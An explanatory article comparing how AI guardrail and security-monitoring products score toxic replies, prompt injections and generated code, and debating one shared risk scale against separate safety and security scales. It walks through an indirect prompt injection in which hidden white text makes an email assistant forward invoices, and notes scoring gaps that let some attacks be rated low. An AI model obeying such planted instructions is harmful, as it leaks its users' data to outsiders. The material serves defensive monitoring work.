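# Scoring harmful content and security threats on one AI risk scale

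## What is being scored, and how products put it on one scale

Organisations often monitor their chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems with software that scans what people type and what the model writes back. When something matches a rule, the software raises an alert and gives it a risk score. A risk score is a number or level, such as 80 out of 100 or "high", meant to show how urgently an event, an application or a model needs attention.

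Many of these products use one scale for very different things. An insult in a chatbot's reply, a stranger's attempt to take over an email assistant and a piece of risky program code can all appear in the same list, scored on the same range, and some products then combine the scores into one total. People disagree about whether this is sensible. Security teams have reasons to want a single list, but researchers who classify the harms of AI often keep such events separate, as do trust-and-safety teams, who handle abusive content on online platforms. The choice matters in practice because people reading the scores have limited time and tend to start at the top of the list.

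### Three events

The first event is a toxic output, which is a model response that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags as abusive, hateful, sexual, violent or otherwise offensive. Webex's *Guardrails for AI Models* gives the example of a customer who asks a virtual agent why his company keeps promoting women, whom he calls biologically unfit to lead. Webex's filter marks the question as toxic. If the filter missed it and the agent agreed with him, the agent's reply would be a toxic output. The damage would be a content harm, meaning harm done by what an AI system says or shows, and would not involve a security breach.

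The second is an indirect prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or message that the model reads. Suppose an assistant can read a manager's inbox and send mail for her. A stranger emails her and includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. When the manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden instruction and forwards the invoices. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Scans*, the documentation for a product that tests AI systems by attacking them, the technique works well because safety filters typically do not check outside content for malicious instructions. This is a security threat, an event in which someone may gain access to data, systems or actions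 they are not entitled to.

The third is unsafe code, meaning model-written code that contains a vulnerability or does damage when it runs. For example, a developer might ask a coding assistant for a function that looks up a customer by name, and the model might write one that puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The function passes all the developer's tests. Months later, a visitor could type a fragment of database language instead of a name and retrieve the whole customer table. The code might also do no harm, either because no such visitor comes or because a colleague spots the flaw in review.

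The team that runs the chatbot would normally deal with the toxic reply, security analysts would deal with the stolen invoices, and the developer who is about to use the faulty function would deal with it.

Jailbreaks are common and hard to classify as either harmful content or security threats. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. The attempt looks like an attack, but the output is often just harmful text. Splunk Lantern's *Understanding and defending against threats to AI apps*, a guide for security analysts, divides AI risks into safety risks, such as hate speech and toxicity, and security risks, such as prompt injection and jailbreaking. Palo Alto Networks also classifies jailbreaks as security risks. So even a product that separates the two categories may count some harmful content as a security risk.

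### Guardrails, severity and aggregation

A guardrail is a filter that checks prompts or responses while a system runs and allows, blocks or logs them. Cisco sells a set of guardrails called AI Defense. Cisco's *AI Defense FAQ* explains that a customer groups guardrails into a policy and attaches the policy to a connection between an application and a model. When a prompt or reply breaks a rule, AI Defense records an event with the time, the application, the rule and the action taken. The action can be "allow", which means that a toxic reply can be recorded as an event and still reach the user.

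Severity is a rating of how bad an event is or could be, usually low, medium, high or critical. Some products use only these levels. Others convert them to points, and someone then has to choose an aggregation rule, which combines several scores into one.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose an application has three alerts in a day, scoring 80, 20 and 20 points. The sum is 120, the maximum 80 and the average 40. If a fourth alert scores 20, the sum rises to 140, the maximum stays at 80, and the average falls to 35, so averaging makes the application look safer after another bad event. Splunk, a Cisco-owned company whose software collects and searches security records, has used more than one rule. In Splunk's explanation of risk factors, the total for a user or machine is the sum of its scores over a chosen time frame. Splunk's newer Entity Risk Score covers seven days and runs from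 0 to 100. It is a weighted average of several inputs, including the sum of the scores, the highest single score and the number of records.

The products below seldom look for unsafe code. They usually have code detection, which flags any code in a prompt or response, whether or not it is unsafe. The faulty customer lookup would trigger it, and so would a harmless line that sorts a list. A coding assistant working properly will trigger it constantly. Splunk's *Monitor security risks* nonetheless lists code detection under security and links it to "improper output handling", an entry in a well-known list of security risks for language models from OWASP, a non-profit body. That entry describes a real danger, but a code detection alert shows only that code was present.

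### Splunk's rule for Cisco AI Defense

Most vendors describe their scoring in general terms, but Splunk publishes its search, so an outsider can trace how a raw event is converted to points. Its *Cisco AI Defense Security Alerts by Application Name* sorts events from AI Defense for security analysts.

The opening lines extract the application, the connection, the action and the direction of the message (prompt or response). Two tests then check the name of the guardrail that fired. An event counts as privacy if the name contains "PII" (personally identifiable information), "PCI" (payment card data) or either of those phrases written out. It counts as security if the name contains "prompt injection" or "code detection". There is no test for toxic or hateful content.

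Next the rule assigns a severity. It tries seven conditions in order and stops at the first that fits.

| Order | Condition | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reply with personal or card data, allowed | Critical | 100 |
| 2 | Reply with personal or card data, blocked | High | 80 |
| 3 | Security event, allowed | High | 80 |
| 4 | Security event, blocked | Medium | 50 |
| 5 | Other privacy event, allowed | High | 80 |
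| 6 | Other privacy event, blocked | Medium | 50 |
| 7 | Anything else | Low | 20 |

If the guardrail detects the hidden line in the manager's mail but lets it through, the event gets 80 points. If the guardrail blocks the line, the event gets 50. The customer lookup and the harmless sorting line are scored the same way. The toxic reply matches only the last row and gets 20, whether or not the customer saw it. The rule distinguishes blocked from unblocked events for security and privacy but not for toxic content, even though a toxic reply insults someone only if it gets through.

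The rule then groups events into ten-minute windows and removes some of them. Allowed prompts and replies that contain personal or card data go to a separate rule. This removes every event that meets condition 1, so the 100 points in the table never appear in this rule's results. If one connection produces five or more distinct security or privacy events within ten minutes, or logs the same event three times, those events go to another rule, which covers repeated high-risk activity.

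Toxic replies cannot trigger that burst rule, since they count as neither security nor privacy. They stay in the search, and its last step merges them into one row for each combination of window, application, connection, action, direction and severity. Each row gets the highest score among its events. A hundred hateful replies that pass through one connection in ten minutes therefore become a single row with a score of 20 and a count of 100. An analyst can see the count in the row, but sorting by score puts the row at the bottom.

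The "low" row also includes harmful content. TrueFoundry's *Cisco AI Defense*, a guide to connecting the product to another company's software, lists Cisco's rule names. Six concern content: harassment, hate speech, profanity, sexual content and exploitation, social division and polarisation, and violence and public safety threats. None of the six matches either of Splunk's tests, so a swear word and a threat of violence both get 20 points. Judging by the names, protected health information (PHI) seems to be scored low too, so a reply that discloses a patient's diagnosis counts as low while one that discloses a card number counts as critical. This is probably an oversight, because Splunk's *Monitor security risks* lists health data under privacy, next to the other two. Some security events may also be scored low by default. Cisco's guardrails cover tool exploitation, for example, and an alert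 with that name would match neither test.

Splunk ships the rule switched off. Once a customer turns it on, it runs every hour over a period that ended ten minutes earlier, so a row can describe something that happened more than an hour ago. A row creates an intermediate finding, Splunk's term for a record that adds to an application's risk and may later contribute to an alert, but it does not open a task for an analyst.

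### Which number counts towards the total

Splunk's settings for the rule also assign the application a fixed 50 points for every intermediate finding, whatever the row's severity. Each row therefore has both the score calculated by the search (80, 50 or 20) and the 50 from the settings, and it is not obvious which one counts toward the application's total.

Splunk's instructions for writing rules suggest that the entity receives the 50. According to them, the person writing a rule enters an integer in the settings, and the entity receives that value. An older Splunk guide describes how to assign a score that the search computes, but most of its examples pass the score along with an extra command, which the rule for Cisco AI Defense lacks. One example, about contact with known malicious hosts, omits the command, but its search also fills in a field that names the entity to be scored, and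 the Cisco search has no such field. A 2021 thread on Splunk's forum, *Assign multiple risk objects in Risk Analysis*, offers some evidence for the computed score. A user, vamshikn72, asked how to give points to several entities at once, and another, bowesmana, replied that if the search results include a score field, Splunk uses that score instead. However, his advice was for a set-up in which the entity fields in the settings are left blank, and here Splunk has filled them in. The entity probably receives the 50, but confirming this would take a test on a running system.

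If the 50 counts toward the total, the graded severities do not affect it. A ten-minute window with an allowed injection adds 50 points to the application, the same as a window with one swear word. The severity appears only in the message attached to the record, which an analyst can read after opening the case. If the search's own score counts instead, the injection adds four times as much as the swear word. The choice would also affect the Entity Risk Score, which depends partly on the number of findings that score 50 or more after adjustment. A toxic reply would be included in that number if it scored 50, but not if it scored 20.

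Neither number comes from measurement. Splunk's *How are risk score calculated for RBA* (the letters stand for risk-based alerting) gives the general formula for the company's ready-made rules as of early 2025:

risk score = (impact × confidence) / 100

Impact is how much damage the threat could do, and confidence is how reliably the rule identifies real threats without false alarms. Both run from 0 to 100, and whoever writes the rule sets them by judgement. Splunk calls the values "somewhat arbitrary". A score of 50 can mean a catastrophic threat with a confidence of 50, or a moderate one with a confidence of 100.

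Confidence may explain why Splunk gives a possible attack the same score as hate speech in two of its rules. One rule monitors Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, and treats unusually long requests as a possible injection or jailbreak. Splunk gives that event 20 points, the same as hate speech in its search for Cisco AI Defense. Long requests are weak evidence of an attack, so a low score is reasonable. But 20 then means "probably nothing" in one rule and "not a security matter" in the other. The labels also differ, since 20 points is "info" in the older guide, where "low" starts at 40, but "low" in the Cisco search.

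### Two other products that score live events

The German engineering group Bosch sells a guardrail product called AIShield Guardian. It comes with 29 ready-made rules for Microsoft Sentinel, a service in which security teams collect alerts from many sources. Each rule has one fixed severity level. The four high rules cover prompt injection and three kinds of personal or business data. Another four are medium, including those for links to malicious websites and leaked secrets such as passwords. Thirteen are low, and the other eight are informational.

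The low group includes toxicity, profanity, racial bias, gender bias, sexual material, code detection and a rule that fires when the model mentions a competitor. An analyst who filters Sentinel by level therefore gets racist replies and mentions of rival firms in the same batch. The check for invisible text is also low, even though an attacker can use invisible text to hide instructions in a message, as the stranger did in the manager's inbox. If Guardian's injection check misses the hidden line and only the invisible-text check fires, the attack is marked low.

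AIShield's rules put different kinds of events on one ordinal scale, which ranks the levels but doesn't give the size of the gaps between them. Each alert keeps its own level, and no rule combines them.

SurePath AI, whose software sits between employees and the AI services they use, combines several ratings into one risk level for each prompt and explains each step. It first works out two intermediate levels. Interaction risk is the highest of three ratings: the risk of the AI service, the risk of the business area the request concerns, and a "safety risk", which is the higher of the ratings for harmful content and prompt injection. Data exposure impact depends on the most sensitive data in the prompt, and it rises if the service trains on what users type or if the business area is high-risk. A matrix then combines the two levels. The overall level is high when both are high, or when one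 is high and the other medium. It is medium when both are medium, or when one is high and the other low. Otherwise it is low.

For example, an employee types a stream of racial abuse into a company chatbot that does not train on prompts. The service and the business area are both low-risk, and the prompt contains no sensitive data. The classifier rates the prompt high for harmful content and low for injection. Safety risk is the higher of these two ratings, so it is high, which makes interaction risk high too. Data exposure is low, and the matrix rates the combination medium.

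Now he types a politely worded injection instead, and the detector rates it high. The higher rating is again high, and the result is again medium. If he does both in one message, the result is still medium, because the maximum depends only on the top value. A system set to block at "high" will block none of the three messages.

Using a different service would change the result. If the same prompts went to a public chatbot that trains on user text, data exposure would rise from low to medium and the overall level from medium to high, for both the abuse and the injection. In SurePath AI's worked example, an employee who pastes colleagues' email addresses into a low-risk service also gets a medium level, the same as for an attempted takeover of the model. Administrators cannot currently change the weights.

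For replies, the overall level is the higher of the service's risk and the reply's safety risk, which here means harmful content or bias. No matrix lowers the result, so a highly toxic reply scores high even though an equally toxic prompt scored medium. This is arguably reasonable, since a company is more responsible for what its chatbot says than for what people type into it. But the calculation for replies doesn't include leaked data or code, so the faulty customer lookup would get the same level as the service.

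### Scores for a system under test

The products so far score things that have happened. Others score what a system does when testers attack it. Those scores are used to decide whether to release the system, repair it or choose another, rather than how to respond to an incident.

Prisma AIRS, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, has a red-teaming tool that attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses. The tool sends prompts from a library of attacks and records which succeed. The library's security category includes prompt injection, jailbreaks, leaks of hidden instructions and attempts to make the system run malicious code. Its safety category includes bias, self-harm, sexual content, drugs and weapons. Each attack has a severity from low to critical. According to *Scans*, the company's in-house experts assess severity "subjectively", based on the sophistication of the technique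 and the impact a success could have.

The result is a risk score from 0 (practically no risk) to 100 (very high risk), based on the number and severity of successful attacks, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reports*. The tool runs each attack several times because a language model may refuse once and comply the next time. It counts a successful attack only once, so an attack that works one time in five counts as much as one that always works. The tool can also have a second model improvise attacks in conversation, starting with simple tricks and moving to more elaborate ones. In that mode, the score depends on how many of its goals the attacker achieved, how many techniques it needed and how complex they had to be.

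Palo Alto Networks does not list category among the inputs to its score. By that description, a system that readily explains how to make drugs can get the same score as one that reveals its internal tools. But the report also gives engineers a breakdown of the results by category and suggests what to fix first. Executives get a summary with the charts and the main risks.

RiskRubric, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, grades models before a company adopts them. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The system uses automated attacks and public information to assess a set of indicators for each pillar, then combines the indicators into composite scores and a letter grade. The security indicators include direct prompt injection, and the safety indicators include the tendency to produce misinformation.

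Reavis, who heads the alliance, imagines a developer who wants to use a new model in a customer chatbot. The security team checks the scorecard and sets conditions, such as extra monitoring if transparency is weak or stricter input checks if the model is easy to inject. In his example, the team works from the pillars. The letter is a quick label for the model and doesn't show which condition to set.

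Cisco sells both kinds of check and reports them separately. In Cisco's *AI Defense* (2024), the console shows live events on one page and model tests on another. The tests report an attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that worked, instead of risk points. According to the guide, testing an application evaluates only the model behind it. This limit matters for the email assistant because the danger in the manager's inbox came from the assistant's power to send mail. A test of the model alone would show that it can follow hidden instructions, but not what the assistant could then do.

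Scores from the two kinds of product are not interchangeable. A Prisma AIRS score of 80 describes a weak system that perhaps nobody has attacked, while an 80 from Splunk's search describes recent activity in a particular ten-minute period. A company that puts both on one dashboard will need different people to respond to each.

### The same event under different rules

The table compares the five. The two products that score systems under test give no fixed level to a toxic reply or an injection, so for them the table shows where such an event enters the score.

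| Product | What it scores | Toxic output | Prompt injection | Code | How scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk's rule for Cisco AI Defense | Live events, in ten-minute groups | Low (20) | High (80) if allowed, medium (50) if blocked | Code detection: same as injection | Highest score in each group; a fixed 50 goes with each finding |
| AIShield Guardian for Microsoft Sentinel | Live events | Low | High | Code detection: low | No combination |
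| SurePath AI | Live prompts and replies | Up to high in a reply; up to medium in a prompt if data exposure is low | Up to medium if data exposure is low | No factor for code | Maximum, then a matrix for prompts |
| Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS | A system under test | Safety attacks, severity set by experts | Security attacks, severity set by experts | Attacks that make the system run code | Number and severity of successful attacks, 0 to 100 |
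| RiskRubric, as Reavis describes it | A model before adoption | Presumably the safety pillar | Security pillar | No published example | Six pillars, composite scores and a letter grade |

The vendors differ most on code detection. Splunk gives an allowed code event the same 80 points as an allowed injection, AIShield rates it the same as naming a competitor, and SurePath AI leaves it out. None of these treatments depends on whether the code is safe. AIShield's choice seems more defensible for a company whose staff write software, since nearly every alert would be a false alarm. Splunk's high score makes more sense for a chatbot that sells insurance, where no reply should contain code.

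Ratings for toxic output range from the bottom of the scale to the top. Splunk and AIShield both rate it low, while SurePath AI can rate the same reply high. The *Guardrails Evaluation Operations Guide* nearly reverses AIShield's order. It rates all five of its harmful-content tests critical, but only three of its seven prompt-injection tests, with the other four rated high. The guide comes from a small project that tests guardrails, so it is weak evidence of industry practice, but it suggests one cause of the disagreement. Its harmful content covers violence, self-harm, weapons and illegal material, while AIShield's toxicity rule has a single level for everything the classifier catches, from rudeness to something much worse. Whoever sets that level has to choose which kind of case to base it on.

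Products also differ in how they score leaked personal data. If a chatbot's reply contains a customer's card number and the guardrail lets it through, Splunk's search rates the event critical before passing it to the dedicated rule. AIShield rates personal data high. SurePath AI treats a card number as critical when an employee types it into a prompt, but does not count it when scoring a reply.

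## The case for one scale: security teams and risk-based alerting

Security teams want a single list mainly because they receive more alerts than they can read. In its guide to risk-based alerting, Splunk estimates that more than 40% of organisations get at least 10,000 alerts a day, over half of them false. At five minutes each, 10,000 alerts would take more than a hundred analysts a full working day. According to a slide deck from Cisco (2025), which cites surveys from 2023, analysts ignore 41% of alerts for lack of time or context. TechIntelPro, reporting on Splunk's 2026 survey of security chiefs, says that burnout affects nearly two-thirds of security teams and that its main causes are alert volume and false alerts. Splunk and Cisco sell products meant to address these problems, so their figures deserve some caution.

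Many alerts are also too weak to judge alone. An article from Splunk on Cisco's network-security tools gives two examples. Someone rejects five login requests on her phone and then approves one, which might be confusion. Someone uploads 400 megabytes to a personal cloud account, which might be a laptop syncing. If two analysts see one event each, both will probably close the case. If one analyst sees that both events involve the same employee on the same afternoon, it looks as if an attacker sent requests until she approved one, logged in as her and copied her files. Splunk calls this combination "a confirmed exfiltration chain". That is a little strong, since both events could still be innocent, but the combination is clearly worth an analyst's time.

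### How risk-based alerting works

Risk-based alerting is a security method that adds up points from many detections about one user, machine or application (an "entity", in Splunk's terms) and alerts an analyst when the total passes a threshold. A detection is a saved search for one kind of suspicious activity. When it finds a match, it writes a record to a shared store, naming the entity and giving it some points. The record usually has a label from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. In ATT&CK, an attacker's aims, such as getting into a network or staying there, are "tactics", and the methods are "techniques".

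Splunk illustrates how impact and confidence set the points with a detection for a command that downloads text from the internet using PowerShell, a Windows administration tool. Attackers use the command to fetch malicious code, but administrators also use it for ordinary work. Splunk gives the detection an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70, so its score is 80 × 70 / 100 = 56.

In *Getting Started with Risk Based Alerting (RBA Part 1)*, Marrable (2022) bases confidence on the percentage of a detection's alerts that a team expects to be real. A high-severity event starts at 75 points. If the team expects a third of the alerts to be real, the multiplier is 0.4 and the event gets 30 points. The team's estimate is a judgement at first, but the team can later check it against the cases it has closed.

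The team can then adjust the points for context. Splunk suggests multiplying by 1.5 when the user is an administrator, though its guide advises keeping multipliers below that because scores pile up quickly. The team can also lower the points, even to zero. A command that lists a computer's network settings is unusual for an accountant but routine for a support technician. If the team gives the technician's command no points, the record remains in the store, and an analyst will see it if something else triggers an alert.

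A second set of searches reads the store and triggers alerts. Splunk supplies two by default. The first fires when an entity's points over 24 hours add up to more than 100. The second ignores points and fires when an entity's records over seven days cover at least three ATT&CK tactics and come from at least four different detections.

Splunk's ready-made detections score between 20 and 100, so a single record cannot trigger the 24-hour rule unless an adjustment raises its score. A team that wants to know immediately about a single decisive event, such as known ransomware, can set that detection to alert directly.

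Splunk's guide illustrates the method with five weak signals about one machine:

| Signal | Where it came from | Attack tactic | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on an unusual port | Network traffic records | Command and control | 10 |
| Possible contact with an attacker's server | Web records | Command and control | 25 |
| Alert from a noisy detector | Intrusion detection system | Initial access | 15 |
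| New program set to run at start-up | Monitoring software on the machine | Persistence | 30 |
| New scheduled task | Monitoring software on the machine | Execution | 35 |

None of these alone would justify waking anyone up. The highest score is 35 and the average is 23, so a product that ranked machines by either number would put this one near the bottom of the list. The sum is 115, which triggers the 24-hour rule.

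Without the noisy detector's 15 points, the total would be exactly 100, and the rule fires only above 100. But the other four signals come from four detections and cover three tactics, so the seven-day rule would still fire. It would also fire if the attacker spread the steps over most of a week. This is probably the best argument for the method, since single alerts tend to miss patient attackers. The guide adds that attackers typically stay inside a network for months, so learning of a weak signal a few hours late does little harm.

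### What customers report

According to Splunk's guide, customers who adopt risk-based alerting see 30% to 80% fewer alerts, and the rest are more often real. A footnote to that range reads "testimonial; unique results will vary". One unnamed customer reports that investigations now take fifteen minutes instead of days, and that the share of real alerts rose from 40% to 90% in under two months.

The guide, 7thdrxn's *Operationalizing Entity Risk Scoring in Splunk Enterprise Security 8.3+*, also warns that alerts may increase at first. A team that does not tune its detections will get as many alerts as before, and one that previously answered only critical alerts may see no reduction, because its old queue was artificially short. 7thdrxn is a Splunk employee who saw alerts fall while a Splunk customer, and remarks that most people don't believe the reduction.

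Testimonials are weak evidence. Disappointed customers seldom write them, and a team can cut its alerts by 80% just by raising the threshold. A convincing independent study would follow the same teams before and after the change and count missed attacks as well as the reduction in alerts. Splunk's range is also for ordinary security alerts, such as malware and strange logins, so even a reliable figure would not show that the method works on a list that includes hate speech.

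### Attacks that combine content and intrusion

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues at Cisco (2025) give the fullest argument for putting hate speech on the list. They argue that existing frameworks treat harmful content and technical attacks as separate concerns, while attackers often link the two. In their example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past content filters and steal training data at the same time. They also describe attackers who use a jailbreak or an injection specifically to make a model produce hate speech, malware or terrorist material.

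Their framework lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Harmful content is one of the objectives, with 25 categories that range from profanity to chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework has a single entry for "Code Detection / Malicious Code Output", so it does not separate harmless code from dangerous code any better than the products do.

Suppose a stranger probing a shop's chatbot gets it to swear and learns that its filters are weak. An hour later he tries to make it reveal other customers' orders, and a guardrail blocks him. If the shop keeps separate lists, the team that runs the chatbot sees one rude reply and the security team sees one failed injection. On a shared list, an analyst can see that the same person was behind both and that the swearing came first. Splunk Lantern gives a similar reason for bringing Cisco AI Defense alerts into Splunk, where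 analysts can compare them with the rest of the company's security data.

In this argument, a toxic reply gets points because it may be a sign of an attack, regardless of how much it hurts the person who reads it. A security team could reasonably give the swearing 5 points even if the customer was badly upset.

The argument's scope depends on how often toxic replies are part of an attack. Chang and colleagues write that attackers "oftentimes" combine the two, but the stolen training data example is hypothetical. They also acknowledge that harmful outputs don't always result from attacks. A chatbot that insults a customer unprompted has failed that customer, but there is no attack chain for an analyst to find.

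Even when events form a chain, a shared taxonomy does not by itself require a shared score. To connect the swearing with the injection, the shop needs the same user or conversation to appear in both records, and its two teams to use the same terms. Cisco's framework offers a "common risk language" for this purpose, but leaves the ranking to each organisation, which should weigh the objectives against its own business, industry and appetite for risk. Splunk's seven-day rule also connects events without adding points, because it counts only tactics and detections.

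### Budgets and hidden rankings

A single score could also help managers decide what to fund. Chang and colleagues want their framework to help organisations direct investment to the highest-priority risks, and a limited budget means comparing those risks, even if only implicitly. Suppose a company can afford only one project this quarter, either a better toxicity filter for its chatbot or a change to its email assistant so that a person must approve each message before it goes out. Either choice ranks a content harm against a security threat. Without an explicit score, the company may choose out of habit or because one team's manager is more persuasive.

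An explicit score at least lets people find mistakes that might go unnoticed in an analyst's judgment. For example, Splunk publishes its search for Cisco AI Defense, so an outsider can spot the apparent gap for health information and ask for a correction.

This is a strong argument for writing the comparison down, but a weaker one for a running total of points. Managers setting a budget compare projects by what each would cost and prevent. They do this a few times a year and have time to read a page of reasons. They could write that approval for outgoing mail comes first because stolen invoices would cost more than rude replies, which is explicit enough without scores of 80 and 20. Points suit the analyst, who has to choose the next case within minutes. An analyst's points are also a poor guide to spending, because they include confidence. A serious danger that the company detects badly will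 score low, even though the company may need to spend money there.

### Keeping noise out of the total

The first objection to adding points is that a harmless event can reach any total if it happens often enough. In an example from Splunk's own documentation, a test server scores 480 points from six records, all produced by one detection that looks for personal data. Splunk acknowledges that this might not seem important on a test server. 7thdrxn also acknowledges that a growing sum can mean that a detection needs tuning rather than that something is wrong with the entity.

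Supporters of the method have several remedies for different problems. The simplest is to change the points for a known pattern. In one of the guide's examples, contact with the Emotet malware scores 100 unless the user belongs to the team that studies malware. This works well for patterns the security team already understands. For other patterns, it only delays the alert, since an event worth 2 points still passes the threshold on its 51st occurrence.

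A team can keep repetition from building up a total by counting similar events once or capping how much one detection may contribute. This makes sense for signs of a break-in, because the tenth identical warning adds little to the first. It fits content harm less well. If a chatbot sends the same slur to a hundred customers, it has insulted a hundred people, and counting the slur once will miss most of the harm.

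Splunk's newer Entity Risk Score discounts noisy detections automatically, which saves a lot of manual tuning. According to Splunk, a detection counts for less if it fires often for the same entity, fires across many entities or has a poor record of finding real threats. One part of the score uses only the highest result from each detection.

Discounting rules that fire often could backfire with AI alerts, however. Splunk's rule for Cisco AI Defense counts as one detection, so if a chatbot swears every day, the rule fires every day, and the discount would also apply to the injections it reports. A customer could avoid this by splitting the rule into separate detections for content and for security.

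Another remedy is to vary the scores. Splunk's guide warns against giving every detection the same points, because interesting combinations then don't stand out. Splunk has not entirely followed this advice. According to the *What's new* page for its ready-made detections, release 5.24 gave 50 points to every detection of a known attack method and 20 to every detection of an anomaly. Because there are only two values, the 24-hour rule comes close to counting records, and either three known attack methods or six anomalies will trigger it. The rule for Cisco AI Defense is an anomaly detection, but its settings assign 50 points.

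None of these adjustments accounts for whether the events have a common cause. Five odd events on one laptop in a day probably do. But Splunk's rule for Cisco AI Defense adds its points to the application, and a public chatbot may have thousands of users. Suppose one user gets the chatbot to swear, another gets a harmless snippet of code, and a third tries an injection that the guardrail blocks. The three resulting rows total 150 points, whether Splunk counts the search's own scores (20, 80 and 50) or the fixed 50 for each. That total passes 100, although the only attack failed and the other two events were unrelated to it.

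Adding up points by user or conversation would solve much of this, if the chatbot can tell its users apart. It would also fit Splunk's other tools better. A sample Splunk alert for the newer score fires at 80 but checks only users' scores, so a chatbot recorded as an application would never trigger it.

### Attack labels on AI alerts

The seven-day rule is the best protection against noise, because it counts a hundred swear words from one detection as one detection. But it skips any record without an ATT&CK tactic, and Splunk's *Detection* page for the Cisco AI Defense rule lists no ATT&CK tactic or technique. As supplied, the Cisco rule's records can therefore count only towards the 24-hour sum, the test most exposed to noise.

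Some AI alerts have labels from MITRE ATLAS, a companion catalogue to ATT&CK that covers attacks on AI systems. Cisco states that AI Defense findings map to ATLAS. Splunk's monitoring pages give an ATLAS label to prompt injection and "N/A" to code detection, and their table has no row for toxic content. An ATLAS label on a monitoring page would not help with the seven-day rule, which checks the record itself for an ATT&CK tactic.

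A customer can add the missing labels, and Microsoft has set a precedent. Its alert about a blocked jailbreak has medium severity and lists two ATT&CK tactics, privilege escalation and defence evasion. If Splunk's records had similar labels, an injection against the email assistant could count alongside a strange login and a new scheduled task, which is the security argument for using one scale.

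Toxic replies are harder to label, because ATT&CK tactics describe what an attacker is trying to achieve. When a chatbot insults a customer with no attacker involved, no tactic fits. A correctly labelled system would therefore count injections towards the seven-day rule and leave out most toxic replies. That seems right for a team whose job is to catch intruders, but it means the rule avoids the noise partly by excluding content harm.

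Splunk's guide also describes how to separate types of risk within one store. The team tags certain records and sets the alert rules to skip them. A company could tag its toxic replies this way and give them their own alert rules. An analyst investigating an injection could still search for the abusive messages that came before it, even though those messages did not count toward the security total.

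## The case for separate scales: harm taxonomies and vulnerability ratings

A team that tags toxic replies and gives them their own alert rules has already begun to use two scales. Some researchers and several large vendors go further and treat content harm and security threats as different kinds of problem from the start. They point to differences in who gets hurt, what causes the damage, how to repair it and what counts as evidence. If they are right, an analyst who sees an insult scored 20 and an injection scored 80 learns little about what to do first, because the two events need different work from different people.

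### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two terms by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Content harm is only one part of safety under this definition, which also covers a self-driving car that misreads the road in heavy rain.

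They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to see whether it still matches. This catches accidental errors, but an eavesdropper, Eve, can rewrite the message and attach a new checksum that matches. Bob ends up with a wrong message either way, but to guard against Eve, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key.

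Remedies for AI systems differ in much the same way. Training a chatbot to be more polite will reduce insults to ordinary customers, but it won't stop a stranger from hiding instructions in a manager's mail. Requiring the manager to approve each outgoing message would protect the invoices but wouldn't reduce the insults.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws the line slightly differently, defining safety as protecting the outside world from the system and security as protecting the system from outsiders. On this view, the two kinds of failure have different victims. A toxic reply hurts the customer who reads it, while a prompt injection first compromises the assistant and, through it, the company whose invoices are leaked.

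Qi and colleagues are most useful on how evidence differs between safety and security. In ordinary use, a developer can estimate how often a chatbot turns abusive from a large sample of conversations and rely on that estimate for some time, because customers are not trying to make it wrong. Attackers deliberately look for failures, and someone who has learned how to trigger a failure may be able to cause it every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times. Security researchers therefore judge a defence by its worst case, and a single successful bypass largely discredits it. If an injection filter stops 99 out of 100 known tricks, a competent attacker will use the remaining one. Safety work depends more on averages. If a chatbot insults one customer in 10,000 and a new filter halves that rate, the filter has prevented half the harm.

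Products that apply one counting rule to both harmful content and security threats have a problem. Palo Alto Networks' red-teaming tool counts an attack that works one time in five the same as one that always works. That makes sense for injections, because the attacker can try again. It makes less sense for a chatbot that occasionally shows bias when talking to ordinary users, because the harm depends mostly on how often that happens.

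The remedies can also conflict. According to Qi and colleagues, training a model on examples of attacks can make it harder to trick but less accurate on ordinary inputs, so an engineer who improves the security result may worsen the safety result. A combined score could stay the same while this happened. Company lawyers also have a reason to keep the two kinds of event separate. In the United States, a company that installed no guardrails could be liable when its model causes tangible harm. If the company followed good practice and a user bypassed its guardrails, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

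Lin and colleagues end by arguing for unified risk management, including real-time monitoring for both safety and security failures. Qi and colleagues also want the two managed together, but with their differences kept explicit, because a label meant to cover both tends to cover only one. They searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about attacks on the model. They also describe how the US Food and Drug Administration already required medical device makers to manage risk, but had to issue separate guidance in 2014 before cybersecurity was explicitly included. Splunk's rule for Cisco AI Defense has the opposite gap, with no test for toxic content.

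### Jailbreaks and the limits of intent

Jailbreaks test a distinction between safety and security based on intent, because an adversary is deliberately trying to produce harmful content. Lin and colleagues list toxic output under safety and jailbreaking under security, as do Splunk Lantern and Palo Alto Networks.

Suppose a shop's chatbot writes the same racist paragraph for two people, a customer who asked about a refund and someone who spent twenty minutes coaxing the chatbot into it for fun. Judged by intent, the first case is a safety failure and the second is a security failure, so a product that ranks security above content gives the second higher priority. But only the customer was hurt, because the other person had asked for the text and was its only reader.

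Intent is also hard to infer from a log, and an analyst has only minutes per case and usually cannot ask the user. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which casual users give hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

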